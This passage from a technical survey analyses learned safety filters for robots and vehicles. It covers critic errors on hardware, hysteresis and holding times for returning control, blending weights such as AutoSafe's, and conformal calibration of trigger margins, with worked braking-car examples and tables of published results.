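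Moving from simulation to hardware causes a further shift. The humanoid experiments included a reference critic that learned from the outcomes of complete simulated runs, which gave it better information than a practical method would have. On flat ground, the share of states leading to a fall that this critic labelled safe rose from 0.1% in simulation to 20% on the real robot. In the task with thrown balls, it rose from 2% to 23%. For the discounted one-step critic, the share on the real robot was 45% on flat ground and 72% with thrown balls. Better learning targets reduced the error considerably but did not remove the gap between simulation and hardware.

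### Late and needless handovers

When Q̂ is too high, the filter can hand over too late, accepting an action after which the fallback can no longer prevent a failure. When Q̂ is too low, the filter hands over needlessly, overriding a safe action. Raising the margin reduces late handovers but adds needless ones.

A critic with a small average error can still cause late handovers, because the filter tests an action at every step. Suppose the critic wrongly passes 5% of unsafe actions and its errors are independent. If the task policy proposes ten unsafe actions per run, the filter lets at least one through in about 40% of runs. In practice, errors at neighbouring states tend to be similar, so a car may drive one route safely many times and fail every time on another.

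A needless handover usually loses only time or progress, but it can cause a crash if the fallback is weak. Suppose the car is 11.5 m from the wall at 10 m/s and the task policy is about to brake at the full 5 m/s², which would stop the car with 1.5 m to spare. A critic that has learned the weaker fallback's value exactly scores this action at about −0.8 m, because the fallback would have to finish the stop at 4 m/s². The filter rejects the action, the fallback brakes at 4 m/s² throughout, and the car hits the wall at 2.8 m/s.

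This case does not contradict the safety proof, which assumes that the system starts with W ≥ 0, because here W is −1 m. An earlier error or a disturbance can bring a car into such a state. Raising the margin then does not help, because the filter would have had to act while the car was still 12.5 m away.

### Making the critic more cautious

Several methods lower the critic's score instead of raising the margin. Their advantage is that the correction can vary from state to state.

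The simplest approach is to bias the critic during training. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) trains a critic to overestimate the probability of failure. A task policy that keeps the estimate below a limit should then also keep the real probability below it. However, the policy also avoids some safe actions, and nothing ensures that the bias is largest where the critic is most often wrong.

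*Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* (2021) compared this kind of critic with the exact safety value for a double integrator, a point mass that the controller can only accelerate or brake. The critic underestimated safety, as intended. The size of the underestimate appeared to vary with the slope of the exact value, so it was not necessarily largest where data were scarce.

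A second approach is to use the lower end of a predicted range. The robot-hand critic predicts a distribution of safety values instead of one number. The filter averages the worst fraction α of this distribution, called the conditional value at risk (CVaR), and takes the lower result from two critics. Suppose a critic predicts a value of 0.5 with 90% probability and −0.5 with 10%. The average is 0.4 over the whole distribution, 0.3 over the worst half, 0 over the worst fifth, and −0.5 over the worst tenth. With the project's trigger margin of 0.001, the filter would accept the action at α = 0.5 and hand over to the fallback at α = 0.2.

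This works like a margin that grows where the prediction is uncertain. It depends on the predicted distribution being wide enough, but a network can predict a narrow range even in situations absent from its training data. The method also leaves the fallback unchanged, still maximising the ordinary average, while the filter tests the lower tail. The fallback's own action may therefore fail the filter's test. If it does, the general safety condition that Wang and colleagues relay no longer holds, because it requires the fallback's actions to pass.

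An ensemble uses the disagreement between several separately trained critics, and its effect depends on how the filter combines their outputs. Suppose each of five critics wrongly passes an unsafe action 10% of the time, and their errors are independent. If one approval is enough, the filter passes the action in 41% of cases. If all five must approve, it passes the action in 0.001% of cases. But if each critic also wrongly rejects a safe action 10% of the time, requiring all five approvals rejects that action in 41% of cases. Critics that learn from the same data tend to make the same errors, so the protection is usually weaker than this calculation implies.

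Tabbara and colleagues use the permissive rule. Each critic has its own fallback, and the task policy keeps control if at least one critic predicts that its fallback could keep the next state safe. This is sound if that prediction is right, because one working fallback is enough. When all critics reject the action, the filter chooses the fallback with the highest score after correcting each critic's score for its measured error.

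One version keeps the chosen fallback until the task policy can resume, while another chooses again at every step. Choosing again lets the filter correct a bad choice, but the filter can also abandon a working fallback for one whose critic overestimates its value. Both versions multiply the computation needed for training and for each decision by the number of critics.

The model of the machine can also be uncertain. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Confidence-Based Filters* (Curi, Lederer and colleagues, 2022) uses a nominal model with an error band that varies with the state and action. Its filter accepts an action only if taking it and then following a learned backup policy keeps the expected safety cost below a limit under the worst model in the band. If the action fails this test, the filter picks the closest one that passes.

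For the car, the band might put the braking deceleration between 4 and 6 m/s². The worst case gives a stopping distance of v²/8 metres. If the brakes really deliver 5 m/s², the car needs only v²/10 metres, so the filter intervenes v²/40 metres too early. This extra distance grows with the square of the speed, as the true stopping distance does. More data can narrow the band and reduce this loss.

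Curi and colleagues also have to tighten their limit because they add up costs over time. The total can be low even when one state is unsafe, if later states have negative costs. A safety value based on the minimum doesn't have this problem.

The guarantee requires that, with high probability, the real machine lies inside the band for all states and actions at once. It also requires an accurate expected cost, which is itself estimated with reinforcement learning, so some of the original problem remains. The guarantee covers only a fixed number of steps, because unbounded noise can eventually push a system out of any bounded safe set.

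UNISafe, as described in the work on adaptive conformal inference, treats unfamiliar situations as failures, so its critic learns to keep the robot away from states where the world model is unreliable. This protects against hazards missing from the data, but it also keeps the robot out of unfamiliar places that are safe.

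## Returning control: hysteresis and minimum holding times

After a takeover, the filter must decide when to return control to the task policy. The rules described so far have no separate condition for this, so the task policy resumes as soon as the value passes the test that is run at every step. *MESA* (2021) gives the same rule for Recovery RL, with one threshold on the learned risk of failure for both taking and returning control. *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (2025) also repeats the choice at each step, using a learned critic and a learned fallback.

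### Why a single level makes control flicker

Suppose the car's true value is exactly at a trigger margin of 1 m, and sensor noise gives the computed value a standard deviation of 0.3 m. Each reading is equally likely to be above or below 1 m, independently of the last one. At ten steps per second, control therefore switches between the two policies five times a second on average.

Hysteresis prevents this by returning control only above a higher level, the release margin. With a release margin of 2 m, noise returns control only if a reading is at least 3.3 standard deviations too high. This happens on about 0.04% of steps, or about once every four minutes.

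This calculation assumes that the noise is independent from step to step, but a critic's errors tend to be similar in neighbouring states. If the critic's estimate is 1 m too high throughout the approach, it is 2 m when the true value is 1 m, and the filter returns control at once. Only a larger trigger margin protects against this kind of error.

Control can also flicker without any noise. Suppose the fallback raises the value by 0.1 m per step and the task policy lowers it by 0.1 m. With a single level, they alternate at every step. With levels of 1 m and 2 m, each acts for about ten steps at a time. More generally, if the fallback raises the value by u per step, the task policy lowers it by d, and the levels are h apart, then

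- one full cycle takes h/u + h/d steps
- the fallback acts for a share d/(u + d) of them.

Widening the hysteresis gap h makes switches rarer but doesn't change the intervention rate, and the machine still goes back and forth.

Wang, Yuan and Ren (2023), in *Learning to Recover for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe this cycle in a simulated robot with a learned critic, a learned recovery policy and a single threshold. When an obstacle stood between the robot and its target, the task policy drove the robot towards the obstacle and the recovery policy drove it away. The robot could stay stuck at the border between the two policies even after training had converged. To fix this, they added a reward that taught the task policy to imitate the recovery policy in risky states.

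Switching can itself be a hazard. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated four-legged robot under a filter. It fell in 9.5% of training runs when learning a pacing gait, compared with 2.5% when learning to walk with its feet close together. They attribute the difference to the fallback's gait being unlike pacing, which meant that each handover changed the robot's gait suddenly and made it wiggle.

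If the fallback is a person, every switch also takes time. *LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) counts each switch as L time steps. Each intervention needs a switch to the person and a switch back, so ten interventions of two steps take 20L + 20 steps, while two interventions of ten steps take 4L + 20.

### Rules for returning control

A filter with hysteresis has to remember who is in control:

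- While the task policy has control, switch to the fallback when the proposed action's value is at or below the trigger margin.
- While the fallback has control, return it when the state's value reaches the release margin.

If the value V can change by at most L metres per second, it needs at least h/L seconds to cross a gap of h metres. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) proves that a hysteresis band ensures a minimum time between switches, and uses this to prove stability. For the car, a gap of 1 m ensures very little, because one step of full acceleration at 10 m/s lowers V by 2.05 m. To guarantee the task policy a full second of control, the gap must be 25 m at 10 m/s but only 5 m from a standstill. The paper allows the band to vary with the state, which would suit this case.

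A minimum holding time is simpler. Once the fallback takes over, it keeps control for a fixed period, such as one second, regardless of the value. This limits the number of switches without a second level, but the timer doesn't measure safety, so the filter still needs a test when the period ends. The hold should apply only to the fallback, because a minimum time for the task policy would stop the filter from intervening in an emergency.

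Much of the analysis of returning control, or reverse switching, comes from runtime assurance, the branch of engineering that developed from Simplex. According to Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, the original Simplex disabled the complicated controller after an unsafe command until someone re-enabled it manually. They propose two automatic rules:

- Simulate the task policy from the present state and return control if it would not trigger the filter within the next T steps.
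- Return control when the state is far enough from the switching boundary.

They used the distance rule for a simulated rover with a top speed of 0.8 m/s. The task policy regained control only when the nearest obstacle was at least 0.81 m away, which ruled out another takeover for the next four steps. The fallback took over in 456 of 10,000 runs, and in those it had control for about 156 steps on average. They report that the system's behaviour was not very sensitive to the exact settings, and that the choice of release rule does not affect safety.

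*SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) returns control to the task policy only in a smaller set of states inside the safe set. This set must be chosen so that no controller can leave the safe set within two checking periods of a release, so the task policy always keeps control for a while. The fallback must also be able to reach the smaller set from every safe state in finite time and stay there for at least one period. Safety doesn't depend on the fallback requirement, but without it the task policy might never regain control.

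They tested the design on a surveillance drone. One filter landed the drone when its battery was low and returned control only once the charge was above 85%. Another protected its flight between waypoints. With the task controller alone, the drone finished one circuit in 10 seconds but could crash. The circuit took 14 seconds with switching and 24 seconds with the fallback alone. In 104 hours of simulation, the fallbacks took control 109 times, and the task controllers were in control more than 96% of the time. The drone crashed 34 times. Each time, the filter had switched, but the computer had not run the fallback in time.

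In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021), the task policy regains control as soon as one of its commands passes a safety check, with no release margin or timer. At each step, a filter builds a plan that starts with the task policy's command and continues with commands from the fallback. It simulates the plan and accepts it only if the system would stay safe forever. Otherwise, it follows the last plan it accepted. In a test with 12 simulated robots crossing a circle, the filter rejected a plan ten times. All the robots reached their targets, and no two came closer than 1.724 units, against a required minimum of 1.7.

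Most of the fallbacks in this work were not learned. Phan and colleagues designed theirs by hand. Their rover braked and then drove off in a safe direction, and their artificial pancreas switched off its insulin pump. Desai and colleagues generated the drone's fallback from a model, using a tool that guarantees the fallback is safe. Mehmood and colleagues used an optimiser with hand-written goals for the robots, and for simulated F-16 aircraft they used neural networks that others had trained to compress a large table of collision-avoidance advice. Their safety proof holds even if the fallback is faulty, because the filter checks every plan before using it, but the check requires an accurate model of the machine.

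### What a release margin keeps and costs

If the fallback is sound and takes over in time, keeping it in control for longer is safe, because the fallback's own value never falls while it acts. The same reasoning applies to the Neural Simplex Architecture, whose fallbacks are certified, so its release rule doesn't affect safety.

Hysteresis makes the filter block some safe actions. Suppose the filter has an exact value, a trigger margin of zero and a release margin of 2 m. The car is moving at 10 m/s with V = 1.5 m, and the task policy selects coasting, which would reduce V to 0.5 m. The filter allows this if the task policy already has control, but blocks the same action in the same state if the fallback has control. The filter is therefore not least-restrictive, even though it takes over no earlier than it would without hysteresis.

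### How a release margin can block the task

A release margin can also leave the fallback in control permanently. Suppose the trigger margin is 1 m, the release margin is 2 m, and the car approaches the wall at 10 m/s with V = 1.5 m. Coasting would reduce V to 0.5 m, below the trigger margin, so the fallback takes over. Full braking holds V at 1.5 m, so the car stops 1.5 m from the wall. Because V never reaches 2 m, the filter keeps the brakes on even if the task policy now commands reverse.

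In the earlier example of blocking, the task policy kept choosing actions that would drive into the wall. Here, the task policy has a safe way out, but the release rule prevents the policy from taking it.

The filter can avoid this by testing the proposed action instead of the state. Reversing from 1.5 m scores 1.5 m, which is above the trigger margin, so the filter returns control. However, this test uses a single level again, so noise can make control flicker. It also returns control to a task policy that would still drive at the wall, and that policy could accelerate for three steps before the fallback stopped it again. If the filter has a model of the machine, it can distinguish the two cases by simulating the task policy for ten steps, because reversing passes at every step and accelerating fails at the fourth.

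Testing the action can still prevent a car that has stopped too close to the wall from backing away. If a disturbance leaves the car at rest 0.8 m from the wall, reversing scores only 0.8 m, because Q includes the present gap. The filter then needs an exception for actions whose Q is no lower than V(x). With exact values, these actions are as safe as the fallback's. With a learned critic, reversing and standing still might have almost equal scores, and a small error could change which one scores higher.

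The fallback can also prevent blocking. The rover could stop as little as 0.21 m from an obstacle, and the release rule would never return control there. Its fallback therefore turned to a randomly chosen safe heading and drove until the rover was 0.81 m clear or had to brake again. But in a passage where some obstacle is always closer than 0.81 m, the rover would never regain its task policy. *SOTER* rules out this outcome by requiring the fallback to reach the smaller set. Full braking does not meet this requirement near the wall. A car stopped 0.1 m from the wall has V = 0.1 m, and two 0.1 s checking periods under full acceleration would lower V by 0.2 m, so the car is outside the smaller set and stays there.

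### When the fallback is unsound

If the fallback is unsound, holding it longer can cause a crash. In the earlier example, the fallback brakes at only 4 m/s², and the car is 11.5 m from the wall at 10 m/s. The filter needlessly takes over from a task policy that was about to brake at 5 m/s².

| Time the fallback keeps control | Result |
|---|---|
| 0.5 s | task policy stops the car 0.6 m from the wall |
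| 1 s | car hits the wall at 1 m/s |
| until the end | car hits the wall at 2.8 m/s |

An early return helps here only because the task policy brakes well. If it accelerated instead, the early return would make the crash worse. A release rule based on the value can't distinguish these cases. The action test can if the critic correctly predicts what follows each proposed action, but the critic in this example evaluates actions as if the weak fallback will finish the stop, so the fallback keeps control.

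### What experiments have measured

No published experiment appears to have varied the release margin of a learned safety critic that hands over to a learned fallback. The closest measurement comes from Yang and colleagues. Their simulated robot had a learned fallback, but it was triggered by hand-written limits on height, tilt and speed. The fallback returned control only if an approximate model predicted that the task policy would stay within these limits for the next w steps of 0.016 s. Yang and colleagues varied w while the robot learned to walk with its feet close together.

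| Look-ahead w | Falls | Uses of the fallback | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 steps | 551 | 106,280 | 1,517 |
| 5 steps | 548 | 104,532 | 1,677 |
| 10 steps | 335 | 116,155 | 1,575 |
| 15 steps | 299 | 157,285 | 1,506 |
| 20 steps | 204 | 194,198 | 1,433 |

Raising w from 0 to 20, which makes the release rule stricter, reduced falls during training by 63% but increased uses of the fallback by 83%. The reward fell by about 6%, well within the spread that Yang and colleagues report. The totals for falls and fallback uses cover all of training, so they also reflect differences in what the task policy learned under each setting.

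On the real robot, the look-ahead took too much computation, so the fallback kept control for one second instead. A model-based controller tuned in simulation also worked better on the robot than the learned fallback. The robot didn't fall in 45 minutes of learning an efficient gait or in 29 minutes of learning to walk with its feet close together. It fell fewer than five times in 28 minutes of learning to balance on two legs. Without a comparison between holding times, these results don't show how much the one-second hold contributed.

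Hoque and colleagues tested true hysteresis with a learned trigger, but on robots that get help with a task from a supervisor. A classifier gives the supervisor control when it predicts that the robot's action would differ too much from the supervisor's. The robot regains control only when the actual difference falls below a lower threshold. On three simulated tasks, this method switched control 60% fewer times on average than SafeDAgger, an earlier method that uses the classifier's single threshold in both directions. In simulated fabric smoothing, it again switched less often than SafeDAgger but needed more supervisor actions. The new method also added noise to the supervisor's actions, so hysteresis was not the only difference between the methods. The supervisor in the three tasks was a learned policy, but its purpose was to perform the task, not to avoid failure.

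de Priester and colleagues (2022), in *Hysteresis-Based RL*, applied hysteresis inside a learned task policy. Near the boundary between two regions, noise can make a vehicle misjudge which region it is in. In two control problems, policies from standard learning algorithms failed, and de Priester and colleagues combined hysteresis with a second stage of learning to correct this. Their method concerns a policy's choice between its own actions, so it gives no evidence about a safety fallback.

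The survey *Physical AI* (2026) lists requirements for safe switching, including rules for returning control without excessive switching. However, Cao and colleagues observe that the intervention rule in learned filters has received relatively little attention and that most designs remain binary. Recent projects have tended to change the action instead of the rule for returning control. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) reduces jitter by sampling 100 or 200 candidate actions and, among those that pass the critic's test, choosing the one closest to the task policy's proposal. If none passes, the fallback acts. The smoother filter in *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* gradually steers the task policy's action as the robot hand approaches the safety boundary.

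## Blending the two actions instead of switching

Hysteresis makes handovers rarer, but each handover still replaces the whole action at once. A blending filter instead mixes the two policies' actions:

a = (1 − λ)·a_task + λ·a_fallback.

The blend weight λ is the fallback's share of the blended action. It is 0 when the safety value V is above an upper level and 1 when V is below a lower level, and it rises between them as V falls. With levels of 3 m and 1 m, λ is 0.5 at V = 2 m. If the task policy commands coasting and the fallback commands braking at 5 m/s², the car brakes at 2.5 m/s².

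The same rule returns control to the task policy, because λ falls as V recovers. Noise also matters less than with a single switching level. On this ramp, a sensor error of 0.3 m changes λ by 0.15, so braking changes by 0.75 m/s² instead of jumping between 0 and 5 m/s².

The two policies still work against each other when they are blended. Suppose the task policy lowers the value by d per step, the fallback raises it by u, and a mixture has a proportional effect. The value settles where the fallback's weight is λ = d/(u + d), because the two effects cancel there. With hysteresis, the fallback is in control for the same share of the time. A robot whose task policy keeps driving at an obstacle therefore stands still in front of it instead of moving back and forth.

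### When a blended action is safe

The filter executes only one point on the segment between the two actions, so only that point has to pass the action test. However, a filter that computes λ from V alone doesn't run this test. It relies on two conditions:

- From some weight onwards, every point on the segment up to the pure fallback passes the test.
- The computed λ is at least that weight.

The moving car meets the first condition because harder braking makes it safer. If it coasts at 10 m/s with V = 0.5 m, braking at 2.47 m/s² is just enough, so every λ from about 0.49 to 1 is safe.

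The second condition requires a wide enough ramp. At 10 m/s, one step of full acceleration lowers V by 2.05 m, and a fallback share of λ reduces this loss to at most (1 − λ)·2.05 m. If λ rises linearly from 0 at V = h to 1 at V = 0, then 1 − λ = V/h, and the loss is at most 2.05·V/h. This never exceeds V if h is at least 2.05 m. The state test needed the same trigger margin at this speed, so blending starts just as early, but with a slight correction instead of full braking.

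An obstacle straight ahead can make a blend of two safe actions unsafe. Suppose a robot must choose its heading now, and any heading within 15° of straight ahead hits a post. The task policy steers 30° to the left and the fallback steers 30° to the right. Either action would miss the post, but any blend with λ between 0.25 and 0.75, including their average, would hit it. A filter using the action test would let the task policy turn left.

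Cao and colleagues point out that a mixture of two valid actions is also valid if the set of valid actions is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Limits such as a maximum steering angle define a convex set. A mixture that respects these limits can still drive the robot into the post, because driving straight ahead is also within them.

The fix is to test the blended action and, if it fails, use the pure fallback. With an exact critic, the safety proof then holds again, because every executed action either passes the test or comes from the fallback. But this can bring back the sudden change that blending was meant to remove. In the example, when λ reaches 0.25, the robot's heading jumps from 15° left to 30° right.

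A learned critic may also be less accurate for blended actions unless its training data include them, as in *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters*.

### Searching for the smallest fallback share

Oh and colleagues don't use a formula for λ. Their filter, designed to assist a driver in a racing simulator, takes 2,000 candidate actions on the segment between the driver's action and the fallback's. It scores them all with the critic and executes the one closest to the driver's action that satisfies

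Q(x, a) ≥ β·V(x),

where β is at least 0 and less than 1. On the segment, the closest action is the one with the smallest fallback share. The robot-hand project uses the same constraint and a similar search for its smoother filter.

If the critic is exact, an unsafe stretch in the middle of the segment does no harm, because the filter tests each candidate separately. In the post example, the left turn passes uncorrected as long as it is about as safe as the right turn.

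The constraint is a discrete-time form of a control barrier function, which is a safety score used by a filter that limits how fast the score can fall. Many such filters need a model of the machine to predict the next score, but this one needs only the critic, so it also works with a simulator whose equations are unknown.

The safety proof takes one line. If V(x) is not negative and the filter accepts action a, then

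V(f(x, a)) ≥ Q(x, a) ≥ β·V(x) ≥ 0.

The fallback's action always qualifies in the safe set, because its Q equals V(x), which is at least β·V(x). This no longer holds outside the set. For example, if V is −1 m and β is 0.7, the constraint requires a Q of at least −0.7 m, but the best action has a Q of only −1 m. Oh and colleagues state one lemma for all states, although its proof works only where V is not negative. Their safety result still holds because it concerns only states in the safe set. In practice, the filter needs a separate rule for negative values, such as using the pure fallback.

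### How β sets the timing

β limits how much of the value the system may lose in one step. With β = 0, the filter accepts any action that keeps the system in the safe set. Oh and colleagues identify this case with the smooth least-restrictive filter of Borquez and colleagues. With β = 0.7, V may fall by at most 30% per step, so the permitted loss shrinks as the system approaches the boundary.

The table compares the two settings for a car that starts 15 m from the wall at 10 m/s. The task policy always coasts, the fallback brakes at 5 m/s², and the critic is exact.

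| Time (s) | V with β = 0 (m) | Fallback share | V with β = 0.7 (m) | Fallback share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 0 | 2.10 | 0.36 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 1.47 | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1.03 | 0.67 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.76 |

With β = 0, the car goes from coasting to full braking in one step. With β = 0.7, it starts braking 3 m earlier and brakes harder with each step. Over these seven steps, the filter with β = 0.7 intervenes five times instead of twice, and the average fallback share rises from 0.29 to 0.35.

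Both filters protect the same maximal safe set, but the one with β = 0.7 is not least-restrictive. At V = 3 m, it rejects coasting, although coasting would leave V at 2 m. A filter with parameter β rejects any action that would lower V by more than (1 − β)·V. It therefore rejects an action that would lower V by 1 m when V is below 1/(1 − β) metres, which is 1 m with β = 0, 3.3 m with β = 0.7 and 10 m with β = 0.9.

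The effect of β also depends on the control rate. The racing filter runs 30 times a second, so a car coasting at 10 m/s loses only 0.33 m per step. With β = 0.7, the filter would intervene at 1.1 m instead of 3.3 m. Matching the behaviour in the table would require a β of about 0.89.

Oh and colleagues measured this trade-off by letting a trained overtaking policy drive in place of a person. They tested ten values of β from 0 to 0.9 for ten minutes each. Higher values reduced jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) and made the controls change less from step to step, but the filter altered the policy's actions more. They scaled the three measures to the same range and added them, and the total was best at 0.7, the value they had already picked after trying the filter themselves. Two of the three measures are of smoothness, so the total favours a higher β than it would if smoothness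 and control counted equally. In their later study, drivers reported more control and comfort with this filter than with hard switching.

### Why the search stays on the segment

In its mathematical form, the filter searches every combination of steering, throttle and brake for the acceptable action closest to the driver's. Oh and colleagues found that this was not safe enough with the learned critic, so they restricted the search to the segment between the driver's action and the fallback policy's. This way, the fallback policy could help compensate for the critic's errors.

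This is likely because a wider search gives the filter more chances to find a dangerous action that the critic overrates. On the segment, every correction moves towards the action of a fallback policy trained for safety. But restricting the search to the segment can make corrections larger than necessary. If the driver only needs to brake but the fallback brakes and steers right, the filter also adds some steering.

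The constraint doesn't remove the need for a trigger margin. Suppose the critic scores the blended action 0.5 m too high, and β is 0.7. When the learned value is 5 m, an accepted action scores at least 3.5 m, so its true value is at least 3 m and the error does no harm. When the learned value is 0.5 m, an accepted action can score as low as 0.35 m, which makes its true value −0.15 m.

If the critic overestimates every value by 0.5 m, the filter brings the learned value smoothly towards zero and the true value towards −0.5 m. The car then hits the wall at about 2.2 m/s, as it would with hard switching and the same error. A margin ε can be added by subtracting it from both value estimates, which gives Q̂(x, a) − ε ≥ β·(V̂(x) − ε). The learned value then stays above ε if the critic's predictions are consistent from step to step.

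### How AutoSafe derives its weight

Cao and colleagues designed their method, AutoSafe, for a task policy that is still learning. With hard switching, the executed action during a takeover doesn't depend on the task policy's proposal, so the policy learns little about how to avoid the next takeover. In a blend, the proposal still affects the executed action whenever λ is below 1.

A policy in training usually chooses its actions partly at random to explore. Cao and colleagues therefore start from a chance constraint, which limits the probability that the executed action fails the safety test. They measure an action's safety by how far its score exceeds the trigger margin. This excess has mean μ and standard deviation σ for the task policy's random action, and it equals M for the fallback's action.

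They assume that the score changes linearly along the segment between the two actions. The blended action then has a mean of (1 − λ)·μ + λ·M and a standard deviation of (1 − λ)·σ. To keep the risk within the limit, the mean must be at least q standard deviations above zero, where q depends on the permitted risk. The smallest weight that achieves this is

λ = (qσ − μ) / (M − μ + qσ),

or zero if μ is already at least qσ.

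Suppose μ = 0.2, σ = 0.2, M = 0.8 and the permitted risk is 5%. Under a normal distribution, q is 1.645, so qσ is 0.329 and λ = 0.129/0.929, or about 0.14. Without blending, zero is one standard deviation below the mean, so the action fails the test with a probability of about 16%. A fallback share of 14% reduces this to 5%. For distributions that are not normal but have similarly light tails, Cao and colleagues give a more cautious q of 2.45 for the same risk, which raises λ to 0.27.

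Blending also makes the executed action less random. If λ depends only on the state, the variance of the executed action is (1 − λ)² times that of the task policy's action, or 74% at λ = 0.14 and 25% at λ = 0.5. The policy therefore explores less as it approaches the boundary, and it doesn't explore at all at λ = 1.

The result depends on the linear assumption, which the post example violates. There, both actions are safe but their average isn't, so interpolating linearly between their scores would wrongly rate the average as safe. Cao and colleagues also derive a condition for scores that are only approximately linear. In the numerical example, allowing an approximation error of up to 0.02 raises the required λ from 0.14 to 0.25.

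### What AutoSafe uses in practice

AutoSafe doesn't calculate this formula while it runs, because estimates of σ and a suitable q can be unreliable during training. It uses a simpler curve with the same general shape:

λ = (exp(p·(1 − m)) − 1) / (exp(p) − 1).

Here m is the safety margin, scaled from 0 at the boundary to 1 well inside the safe region, and p sets how sharply the weight λ rises as m falls. At m = 0.5, λ is 0.38 with p = 1 and almost zero with p = 25. At m = 0.1, λ is 0.85 with p = 1 and 0.08 with p = 25.

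A network chooses p between these limits for each state, and training adjusts the network and the task policy together to increase the task reward. When the fallback's goal conflicted more with the task, training raised p and so reduced the fallback's share. The 5% limit in the derivation therefore doesn't apply to the working method.

AutoSafe instead relies on a hard trigger for safety. It sets λ to 1 if the proposed action or the current state fails the monitor's test. It doesn't test the blended action, so it doesn't include the repair for the post example.

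The fallback in AutoSafe is designed by hand, not learned. It is a Simplex controller that multiplies the state by a fixed matrix, which Cao and colleagues calculate in advance from a linear model of the machine. The same calculation produces the monitor, whose score is 1 at the controller's set point and 0 at the edge of the controller's ellipsoidal recovery region. The experiments therefore test blending without the errors of a learned critic or a learned fallback.

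This design also makes averaging less risky. In a linear model, blending two actions produces the same blend of the two next states. An ellipsoid is convex, so if both next states lie inside it, the blended one does too. An obstacle in the middle of the safe region would make the region non-convex. In a further simulation with a quadrotor, Cao and colleagues represented an obstacle by flat planes along its faces and updated the planes as the quadrotor moved.

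### AutoSafe's results

Cao and colleagues trained policies on four simulated tasks, with five runs per method: balancing a pole on a cart, controlling blood glucose, flying a quadrotor to a target and walking a four-legged robot over uneven ground. One baseline, SimplexRL, switches abruptly between the task policy and the same fallback. Another uses a control barrier function to choose the nearest action that satisfies its safety constraints. Each cell gives the average return, then the average number of safety violations.

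| Task | AutoSafe | SimplexRL | Barrier function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 477.7; 0 | 384.5; 0 | 448.2; 43.8 |
| Blood glucose | −131.2; 0 | −124.0; 0 | −143.4; 13.4 |
| Quadrotor | 740.8; 0 | 17.5; 50.0 | 132.4; 876.6 |
| Four-legged robot | 2,015.2; 0 | 1,880.5; 0.2 | 12.9; 17,502.0 |

AutoSafe had the higher return on every task except blood glucose, where SimplexRL did slightly better. On the four-legged robot, the difference between the two was much smaller than the variation between runs.

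The barrier-function results are weak evidence about such filters in general. Cao and colleagues used the plain distance to each limit as the barrier, which, like g for the braking car, ignores how far the machine will travel before it can stop. They also report that the filter's optimisation often had no solution near the boundary and that more tuning might help.

The absence of violations depends partly on the trigger margin. The results for the quadrotor and the four-legged robot match those that Cao and colleagues report elsewhere for a margin of 0.5. With a margin of zero, AutoSafe averaged one violation on each task. The margin affected both methods on the four-legged robot.

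| Trigger margin | AutoSafe return | AutoSafe violations | SimplexRL return | SimplexRL violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,485 | 1.0 | 1,559 | 1.4 |
| 0.25 | 2,550 | 0.6 | 2,073 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 2,015 | 0 | 1,881 | 0.2 |
| 0.75 | 1,479 | 0 | 1,970 | 0 |
| 1 (fallback only) | 1,417 | 0 | 1,417 | 0 |

Eliminating AutoSafe's last violations reduced its return by about 40%. At a margin of 0.75, hard switching was equally safe and had a higher average return. But earlier intervention did not always reduce the return. On the quadrotor, AutoSafe's return rose from 498 at a margin of zero to 741 at a margin of 0.5.

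Blending also had its largest advantage on the quadrotor task. Hard switching achieved a return of 17.5, close to the fallback's 11 when acting alone. SimplexRL also took 0.31 ms to choose an action, compared with 2.70 ms for an unfiltered policy. Cao and colleagues explain that it runs faster when the fallback acts, because the fallback needs only a matrix multiplication. The fallback was therefore probably in control most of the time, which would have left the task policy with little experience to learn from.

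A separate cart-pole experiment varied how much the two policies conflicted. The fallback always moved the cart to the centre, while the task was to balance the pole at the centre, 0.1 m away or 0.2 m away. For the two off-centre targets, hard switching stopped reducing the intervention rate after about 20,000 training steps, and its estimates of future reward became unstable. With AutoSafe, the fallback's share continued to fall.

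Blending alone did not make training safe. Cao and colleagues also tested AdaLam, an earlier method that adjusts the blending weight to improve task performance without explicitly enforcing safety. AdaLam averaged about 40 violations on the cart-pole, 961 on the four-legged robot and more than 47,000 on the quadrotor. Violations increased sharply as the fallback's share fell.

Finally, Cao and colleagues trained a policy on a physical cart-pole. A Raspberry Pi, a small single-board computer, ran AutoSafe 50 times a second, while a remote workstation periodically updated the policy. They report that the system operated safely over three runs and that its performance improved as the fallback's share fell. They describe only runs with AutoSafe, so the trial doesn't show whether hard switching would have done worse.

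## Setting the trigger from data: what calibration guarantees

Switching and blending filters both need a trigger margin at least as large as the critic's overestimate of what the fallback can achieve. Designers rarely know the size of that overestimate. Calibration estimates it from data and gives a margin with a permitted error rate.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to bound its next one. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, explain that the bound holds for any model, however inaccurate. For a safety critic, the procedure could be as follows:

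1. Define a score for the critic's error, such as the number of metres by which it overestimates safety, or zero if it doesn't.
2. Compute this score for n calibration states that the critic did not see in training.
3. Choose a permitted error rate α, sort the scores from smallest to largest, and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it q.
4. In a new state, assume that the critic overestimates safety by at most q.

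With 99 calibration states and α = 0.1, q is the 90th smallest score. If a new state comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. It has a 10% chance of being one of the ten largest, so the overestimate exceeds q with probability at most 10%.

This argument requires the states to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Successive states of one run are not, because each depends on the one before.

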